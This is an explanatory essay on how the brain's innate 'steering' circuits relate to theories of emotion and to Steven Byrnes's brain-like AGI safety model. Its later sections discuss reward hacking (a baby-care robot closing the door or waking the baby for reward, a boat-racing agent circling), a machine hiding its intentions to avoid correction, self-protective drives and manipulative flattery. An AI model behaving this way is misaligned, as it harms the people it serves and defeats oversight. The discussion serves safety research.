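TheScienceBreaker's *How does the brain orchestrate survival* describes an experiment on the paraventricular nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that controls several hormones. Researchers recorded from its neurons in mice and then identified each neuron's type. They looked for neurons that responded in only one behavioural state and found none. But neurons of the same type often responded alike, and the researchers could predict a neuron's activity from its type. They compared the types to instruments in an orchestra, which plays different symphonies with different combinations of the same instruments.

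This result makes cell types useful for understanding behaviour, but it rules out a one-to-one match between cell types and emotions, at least in this nucleus. The steering system is also harder to copy, because a list of the cells would not show which combinations matter.

The atlases provide even less evidence about feeling, because two neurons that use different genes might produce different feelings or none. Chen and Macosko cite the patient who felt shame when a current reached her hypothalamus as evidence of complex emotions in the steering subsystem, but the current also affected her cortex.

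### Where the boundary is unclear

The amygdala has neurons on both sides of the proposed boundary. Yao and colleagues group the excitatory neurons of its lateral nucleus, where rats learn to associate a tone with a shock, with those of the cortex. The striatum-like part of the amygdala includes the central nucleus, which sends signals to the brainstem, and the medial nucleus. Many neurons in this part closely resemble neurons at the front of the hypothalamus. Standard maps of the mouse brain nevertheless class it with the striatum, which is involved in learning.

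These similarities suggest that the line between the two subsystems is better drawn through the amygdala than around it. The line still isn't sharp, because cell types change gradually from the striatum-like amygdala and pallidum to the hypothalamus. The thalamus is also hard to classify. It has very few cell types for its size, like a learning structure, but Chen and Macosko don't include it in either subsystem. A low number of cell types is therefore not enough to identify a structure that learns from scratch.

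### How independent the support is

Chen and Macosko thank Steven Byrnes, whose model of the brain uses the same two subsystems, for "the inspiration for the subsystem concept". They also cite his work and say that he helped during the writing. They compare the steering subsystem to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles particular rules, such as those for tax. Byrnes had used this comparison in *Book review*, a post about a book on the hypothalamus. In his example, the genome includes a rule that a starving animal should have less interest in sex and more tolerance of pain.

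Their agreement with Byrnes therefore adds little to the case for his model, beyond showing that two experts on brain cells find it plausible. Chen and Macosko led the team behind one of the 2023 atlases, but the data have independent support, because Yao and colleagues found the same concentration of types with their own cells and methods. Yao and colleagues had not expected this result. Hongkui Zeng, who led their work, told The Scientist, in *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain*, that her team had assumed the rest of the brain would be organised like the cortex.

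Yao and colleagues also proposed their own division, between lower regions that serve survival and upper regions that help an animal adapt. Their division is closer to independent support for Byrnes, but it leaves out a central claim of his model, that the lower regions send signals that train the upper ones. Counting cell types can't test that claim. The best evidence for it is still that mice learn from stimulation of the hypothalamus.

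### How the three theories fit the atlases

The distribution of cell types gives Panksepp's theory some support. Langlieb and colleagues found particularly high variety in the PAG, the lateral hypothalamus and the BNST, all of which are on his list of emotional structures. His theory requires the genome to build specialised circuits in these regions, and the genome evidently does build specialised cells there. But the atlases don't support his number of systems or his claim about raw feelings.

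Barrett can interpret the same cells as equipment for regulating the body and producing actions. An animal that must manage its salt, temperature, food and hormones needs many specialised sensors and controls, and her theory needs an inherited standard for judging the state of the body. The orchestra-like activity in the paraventricular nucleus also fits her view that the same neurons can take part in different states. The atlases are a problem only for the stronger position that the brain inherits little more than a general ability to learn. They don't show whether the inherited units of behaviour are as small as she suspects.

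LeDoux asked whether people have the survival circuits found in other animals. Most cell types in the human atlases match those in other animals, which makes shared circuits likely but doesn't settle the question. His defensive survival circuit includes both parts of the amygdala, and the cell types suggest where to divide the circuit into a part that learns about threats and a part that organises the response. These findings don't affect his account of conscious fear, because a cortex built from repeated cell types could still represent danger to oneself if it received the right signals.

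## Copying the steering system in an AI design

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks that all human motives, including compassion and a sense of justice, come directly or indirectly from circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If he is right, engineers who understood those circuits could give a machine similar motives. He worries about what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would learn and plan roughly as a human brain does. Its programmers would have to decide what to reward, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to do this safely.

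Steven Byrnes published his model of the brain in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. In his summary of the changes, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he still treats the choice of rewards as unsolved.

### A brain in two parts

In Byrnes's model, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia, including the striatum. He thinks these structures "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs are random early in life, like those of an untrained neural network, and gradually become useful with experience. The genome specifies how they learn and how their areas connect, but not what they will learn. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs innate behaviours and trains the learning subsystem.

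The steering subsystem can change with experience without learning from scratch. Byrnes compares much of this change to a video game keeping track of a player's health and possessions. For example, the attack cells in a mouse's hypothalamus can form stronger connections after the mouse wins several fights and still belong to the steering subsystem.

Byrnes admits that his division resembles MacLean's triune brain, but he doesn't think one part is older than the other. Even fruit flies seem to have both, since smells reach one structure that learns and another that handles innate responses. The telencephalon, which is mostly learning subsystem, makes up 87 percent of the brain in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs. Byrnes takes this as a sign that flexible intelligence needs a large learning subsystem, though it doesn't show that the subsystem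 starts out empty.

The claim that the cortex starts out empty is the most disputed part of the model. Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker among those who would reject it, because they think the cortex contains inherited modules for particular kinds of thinking. The closest view to his own that he has found in print is in a 2017 book by George Ellis and Panksepp's collaborator Mark Solms. The evidence from blind people and rewired ferrets doesn't settle the matter, but an engineer may not need a cortex that starts out empty. Much of the model still works if the cortex inherits some useful structure, as long as the genome can't specify in advance which cells will come to represent a particular concept.

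### Why the steering subsystem needs its own senses

Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which often means a diving bird. A brainstem circuit seems to be enough to produce this response. The visual cortex is much better at recognising things, so a second, cruder visual system may seem wasteful.

Byrnes argues that the genome couldn't use the visual cortex to make a mouse run when it sees a bird. The genome would have to connect the cells that represent the bird to the cells that start the running before the mouse had seen anything. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the cells that come to represent a bird depend on experience and differ between mice, and some mice may never form the category. A reliable reflex therefore needs a detector that develops the same way in every mouse, and the superior colliculus provides one. Taste similarly has both a nucleus in the brainstem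 and an area of cortex.

The strength of this argument depends on how unpredictable the cortex is. In most people, faces come to activate roughly the same patch of cortex, so the genome could in principle direct a connection there. But a connection to a patch that has not yet learned anything would not help a mouse meeting its first hawk.

Programmers would face the same difficulty. They can't attach a reward to a machine's concept of "a person in pain" before the machine has learned that concept. They could look for it inside the network afterwards, but Byrnes points out that a machine that keeps learning will keep changing, so they would have to keep looking. But he considers it trivial to build a fixed detector for something simpler, such as human speech, with existing tools.

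### How the steering subsystem trains the rest

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards what to do. Many algorithms of this kind learn from a reward prediction error, the difference between how well things are going and how well the system expected them to go:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received now. V(s) is the total future reward the system predicted in the situation it just left, and V(s′) is the total it predicts in the situation it just reached. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

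Suppose a hungry rat is in a corner of a cage that it values at 2. It turns and smells food, a situation it values at 6. It hasn't eaten yet, so r is 0. If γ is 0.9, the error is:

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4

The rat then raises its value for the corner by a fraction of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises from 2 to 2.34, and the rat is slightly more likely to go there next time. If it reaches the bowl and finds it empty, with nothing further to expect, the error is 0 + 0 − 6 = −6, and the smell loses some of its value. (The numbers are invented.)

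In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem determines r and the learning subsystem learns V. *Big picture of motivation*, another part of his series, compares this to "actor-critic" learning, in which one component learns to predict rewards and another learns to choose actions. Animals whose cortices use much the same general learning method could turn out very different if their rewards differ. For example, a squirrel might get a reward for burying nuts and a person for gaining status.

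A single reward would not be enough to explain laughter or shame. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk magazine, describes Byrnes's solution, a set of circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem, such as crying, getting goosebumps or fleeing. Byrnes expects to find them mainly in the striatum and related structures, and there may be hundreds or thousands. For laughter, the process might go like this:

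1. A baby's hypothalamus detects a mild sign of danger, such as tickling, while everything else suggests that she is safe. This makes her laugh.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many cells in her cortex. Connections from cells whose activity helps to predict the laughter grow stronger, and the others weaken.
3. Years later, somebody tells her a joke. It activates some of the same learned patterns, and the Thought Assessor predicts laughter.
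4. The prediction reaches the hypothalamus and helps to set off a real laugh, although nobody has touched her.

A similar process might make a scientist ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, even though no innate circuit represents "colleague" or "scientist".

The predictions also influence the behaviours they predict. Someone may cry at a funeral partly because her brain has learned that she cries at funerals. This feedback is useful, but if the steering subsystem always followed the prediction, it could never correct a mistaken one. It therefore needs independent evidence, which is another reason for it to have its own senses.

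Songbirds provide some of the best evidence for part of this account. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to Marblestone, its dopamine cells respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or moves further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So an animal can compute a reward from something it has learned, and can change how it does this depending on the situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to separate compartments of the brain structure the flies use to learn about smells. This fits the idea of many training signals, but the evidence from birds and flies doesn't show that people have a Thought Assessor for shame. Marblestone acknowledges that Byrnes hasn't fully worked out the biology or the algorithms.

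### Innate behaviours and learned emotion concepts

In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Byrnes uses his two subsystems to combine the two sides of the emotion debate. The steering subsystem runs innate behaviours such as laughing, vomiting, smiling genuinely and reacting with disgust. "Anger" and "happiness" are emotion concepts, which people learn like any other concept and store mainly in the cortex. These behaviours are unlikely to match the concepts one to one, because evolution had no reason to build a circuit for each English word.

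Byrnes doesn't insist on which of these should be called "emotion". In the comments he makes up the word "florp" for the state of a creature's hormones, signalling molecules and cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A baby has a florp before it has any emotion concepts. Byrnes thinks that calling a dog angry is partly a claim about its florp, and that the claim can help predict whether the dog will bite.

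*The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, a reply to van Heijst and colleagues, calls basic emotion theory and Barrett's own theory irreconcilable. Byrnes's compromise could still be true, because it is a third theory that keeps only part of each. He takes inherited behaviours from basic emotion theory but doesn't expect each one to match a familiar emotion. He also takes learned concepts from Barrett but rejects her account of prediction, which he finds confused.

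Byrnes and Barrett disagree about how actions come about. Barrett holds that categorising a situation is part of assembling the response to it, while Byrnes treats a learned category as one input to a circuit that can also work without it. The animal experiments support Byrnes's view, at least for attack, defence and parenting, because stimulating marked cells in the hypothalamus produces organised behaviour, and rats without a neocortex still play. Barrett could still be right that a person's categories normally affect when such circuits become active and what the person does next.

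Another challenge is that the line between what an animal inherits and what it learns may not be clean. Barrett and Finlay, in *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors*, describe an influential scheme that arranges defensive behaviours along a continuum. Rapid, obligatory reflexes are at one end, flexible actions aimed at a goal are at the other, and fixed action patterns and habits fall in between. Many real behaviours would lie in the middle, and Byrnes would have to explain them as joint products of his two subsystems. *The Emergence of Emotion* compares emotions to walking, which people evolved to do well but which emerges during development rather than following a genetic programme. If emotions are similar, an engineer might have to copy relevant features of the body and of the world in which a child grows up, as well as the inherited circuits.

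### What each theory would have an engineer build

Each of the three main theories of emotion implies something about what an engineer would have to supply, though none is a design for a machine. The table includes Byrnes's model for comparison.

| Theory | What the engineer supplies | What the machine learns |
|---|---|---|
| Panksepp | Seven drives, each with a few triggers, a set of actions and a raw feeling | More triggers, better ways to act, and mixed emotions such as jealousy |
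| LeDoux | Survival circuits that detect challenges and respond to them. For conscious fear, also a network that represents the machine's own situation | Which cues predict danger, and what it means to be afraid |
| Barrett | A body or an equivalent store of resources to regulate, a standard for judging its condition, and a general ability to predict and categorise | Emotion concepts, from the people around it |
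| Byrnes | A large learning system, a separate set of detectors and innate responses, and a reward function with many terms | A model of the world, plans, and links between its concepts and its innate responses |

In LeDoux's version, a machine could have a circuit for protecting children without being conscious of anything, which would suit an engineer who wants useful behaviour and has no need for feelings. If Panksepp is right, however, a close enough copy of PANIC/GRIEF might suffer when it is alone, though his animal experiments can't show whether a silicon circuit would feel anything.

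Barrett's version looks the simplest, but it raises a safety problem. A machine whose only innate standard was the condition of its own resources would have a strong reason to protect itself and no basic reason to care about people. It might learn to value those who kept it supplied, as an infant learns to value its parents, but it would have less reason to value them once it could supply itself. Infants may also have innate social drives that keep them attached to people.

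Panksepp's theory seems the closest to Byrnes's, since both put inherited drives below the cortex, but an engineer couldn't use Panksepp's seven systems as Byrnes's steering subsystem. FEAR includes the lateral amygdala and SEEKING includes the nucleus accumbens, both of which Byrnes puts in the learning subsystem. The engineer would have to divide each system into an innate part that provides the training signal and a part that learns from it. Byrnes may also have to move part of the amygdala to the steering subsystem, given what the cell atlases show.

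The number seven isn't special in Byrnes's model either. Theorists have never agreed on how many innate emotions there are. *Emotional practices part 1* (2020) mentions that the psychologist Silvan Tomkins counted eight and Ekman six. Byrnes expects a long list of drives, many without everyday names. The mouse experiments support him, since defence alone seems to need several circuits.

The third mismatch is the role of feeling. Panksepp made feeling one of his criteria for a primary emotional system, and he thought it functioned as reward. In Byrnes's model, a signal counts as a reward because of how it changes the learning subsystem, whether or not anyone feels it. An engineer can copy that function without first explaining consciousness.

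### From mammalian values to reward functions

The idea of using affective neuroscience, Panksepp's field, in AI safety is older than Byrnes's model. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested that the field could help researchers describe human values, because people share many basic motives with other mammals. They wanted to separate a machine's ability to reason from its goals. Their suggestion was a research direction and not yet a design, since knowing which motives mammals share isn't enough to turn any of them into a training signal.

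*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, is closer to engineering. It considers several ways neuroscience might make AI safer, including training AI systems on recordings of brain activity and inferring the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning tends to reduce. Marblestone, one of its authors, gives inferring loss functions a much larger role in his own article. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules, but have paid much less attention to what signals should drive the learning. He proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. A difference in behaviour might then point to the circuit responsible, though he expects this to require very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

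Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to the part of a chess program that awards +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, except that an animal's version has many terms. Companies usually train a language model and then adjust it with rewards based on people's judgements of its answers. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems may be hard to align with human intentions because they lack the many opposing drives that evolution gave animals.

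This doesn't follow from the number of cell types in the hypothalamus, and Chen and Macosko's own examples count against it. People have the full set of drives and still become addicted to drugs and eat too much sugar. Chen and Macosko compare this to an AI playing a boat-racing game that learned to circle and collect bonuses because that scored more than finishing the race. Opposing drives may help when one of them goes wrong, but each extra term in a reward function also gives a capable learner something else to exploit.

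Byrnes is more selective about which drives to copy, and sorts the possible ones into three groups:

- Drives that a machine may need to become generally intelligent, such as curiosity or an interest in human language.
- The other human drives, such as sympathy, guilt, status-seeking, hunger and the fear of spiders.
- Drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

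Byrnes thinks programmers will include the first group because their machines won't work well otherwise, and will add drives from the third because they are profitable, but nobody has to include sympathy. He cites people with psychopathic traits who understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but don't care about it. They are evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on ordinary human sympathy, although they don't show that a mind could do without every social drive.

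*Two paths forward*, also from his series, distinguishes a "social-instinct AGI", which would have some of the drives behind human kindness, from a "controlled AGI", whose designers would give it motives that keep it under human control. Byrnes warns that being raised by a loving human family would not be enough to make a machine safe. The machine would keep learning after it left home, and he expects its reward function and the real world to matter more than its childhood in the long run.

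A separate drive module doesn't need to contain human drives. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, proposes one that would decide what an AI agent keeps pursuing, while a language model worked out how to pursue it. He has tested only a tiny version of the drive, without the language model. In the test, a controller with twenty adjustable numbers steered a simulated bacterium around a dish. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When one expired, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller replaced it.

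In the first test, the evolved controllers kept the bacterium just inside the feeding area by combining a constant backward push with a crude guidance signal already in the simulation, rather than learning to steer towards food with their sensors. A hand-built controller that used the sensors did better, so the evolved strategy was a shortcut. When Shkolnikov made the guidance signal out of date, the controllers did learn to use a sensor, and the time spent near food rose from about 3 percent to between 68 and 86 percent. The results show that useful drives can emerge in a system that can't reason, but they may not be the drives the designer intended. Shkolnikov's module keeps adapting, whereas Byrnes wants the innate part to stay mostly fixed, so the two proposals would fail in different ways.

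### CARE as a reward function

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has become more hopeful about AI because a mother's instincts let a baby influence somebody far more intelligent and powerful than itself. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn this idea into a research programme, though a speculative one. Panksepp's CARE system is the obvious place to start.

The parenting circuit in mice has separate outputs for grooming, effort and attention. An engineer designing a robot to look after babies could copy this general arrangement. A fixed detector for crying might trigger outputs that turn the robot towards the sound, give the baby priority over other tasks and let the robot use more energy. The engineer would presumably leave out the effect of hunger, which can make female mice attack pups, because a similar response to a low battery could make the robot attack the baby.

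The robot would also need a reward. Suppose the detector rates distress, D, from 0 to 1, and the reward is the amount by which the rating falls:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The robot would have to learn everything else, including that milk helps with hunger, that a wet nappy is uncomfortable, and that a baby with a fever may be in danger even when it is quiet. A circuit like a Thought Assessor could learn to predict crying from these situations, so that the robot acted before the baby cried. The circuit would do less well with fever if the baby never cried about it, because the detector would give it nothing to learn from.

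The table shows how the reward could mislead the robot. (The numbers are invented.)

| Action | Detector's rating | Reward | Effect on the baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed the baby | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0.6 | Less hungry |
| Close the door so that the crying is inaudible | 0.8 → 0 | 0.8 | Still hungry |
| Switch off a doll that makes a crying sound | 0.9 → 0 | 0.9 | None |

The doll is a false trigger, like a cuckoo chick in the nest of small birds. The birds feed the chick because its gaping mouth and calls set off their urge to feed their young. The closed door is worse in one way, because the robot has a real baby to look after and learns to avoid hearing it.

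Small details of the formula also matter. Suppose the engineer rewards falls in distress but does not penalise rises. The robot could wake a sleeping baby, raising the distress rating from 0.1 to 0.8 without penalty, then gain 0.7 by comforting it, and repeat this all night. The formula above subtracts 0.7 for waking the baby and adds 0.7 for comforting it, so the robot gains nothing by upsetting the baby. However, this does not solve the problem of the closed door.

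An engineer could add a second detector, such as a camera pointed at the baby's face, or a penalty for leaving the room. Each addition would block a shortcut the engineer had thought of. Byrnes says researchers already work this way. They train a system, look at what it does, change the reward and try again. He expects the method to fail once a machine can anticipate the correction and avoid it by hiding its intentions.

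Even a perfectly working CARE system might not be what people want in a powerful machine. A mother cares much more for her own baby than for a stranger's, and may attack to protect her own. She also decides what is good for the baby, often against its wishes. Adults would probably want a machine that cared about them and also did what they asked, but natural selection did not shape the parenting circuit of a mouse to do both.

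### What stands in the way

The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how human social drives work. Researchers can make a mouse groom a pup by activating a marked group of cells, but they don't know how a person comes to feel sorry for a stranger in a news report. Byrnes gives examples of possible mechanisms in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, but says he means them only to illustrate the kind of algorithm researchers should look for.

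He offers several reasons to think such mechanisms exist. One is that a reinforcement learner whose reward is always zero will never start fighting for justice. Another is that researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus for parenting and company as well as for aggression. The first argument shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that it needs an innate drive for justice, since people might learn to value justice because other people approve of it. The second is stronger, although parenting in mice is very different from human compassion.

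Even with a complete map of the human drives, engineers would have to choose which ones to copy. Mouse experiments suggest that the hypothalamus supports jealousy, retaliation and the pursuit of dominance as well as care. Some of these drives may be separable, since the cells that make mice groom pups are different from the ones that make them attack rivals. But a drive that looks harmless alone may depend on others to keep it in check. For instance, people who want approval usually also feel some guilt about lying to get it, and a machine with the desire for approval but not the guilt might become very good at flattering people.

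The steering system also receives signals from the cortex. The prefrontal cortex can change how readily a mouse flees, and learned predictions may help to set off laughter and tears. A copy of the hypothalamus alone would therefore contain circuits that depend on signals the rest of the machine might never send. Byrnes's model includes these signals, so they don't refute it, but they make the plan harder. A reader asked him whether curiosity might come from the way the cortex is organised and not from the steering subsystem. Byrnes replied that when a connection between the two does something important, it is somewhat arbitrary which side to assign it to. An engineer would still have to get the connection right.

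The plan also assumes that future AI will resemble the brain closely enough for a steering subsystem to be built into it. Byrnes doubts that large language models will reach general intelligence, and Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety if they do. The assumption looks riskier than it did in 2022 because language models have improved so much since.

Language models can acquire something like the learned half of Byrnes's account without a hypothalamus. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes seems to react emotionally. They found internal representations of emotion concepts and explored what these mean for whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*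 suggests that these representations form because training pushes the model to act as a character with human-like traits, and because the model also develops general representations of abstract ideas.

The finding fits Barrett's claim that emotion concepts can be learned from other people, since no engineer gave the model a circuit for fear. It doesn't show that the model feels anything, or that children learn their concepts in the same way. *How emotions affect LLMs*, from Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains, but says the experiments show that something like psychiatric monitoring could be useful for these models. In Byrnes's terms, a model that represents fear and sympathy still needs something to determine what it pursues, and it can use a concept of sympathy for manipulation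 as well as kindness.
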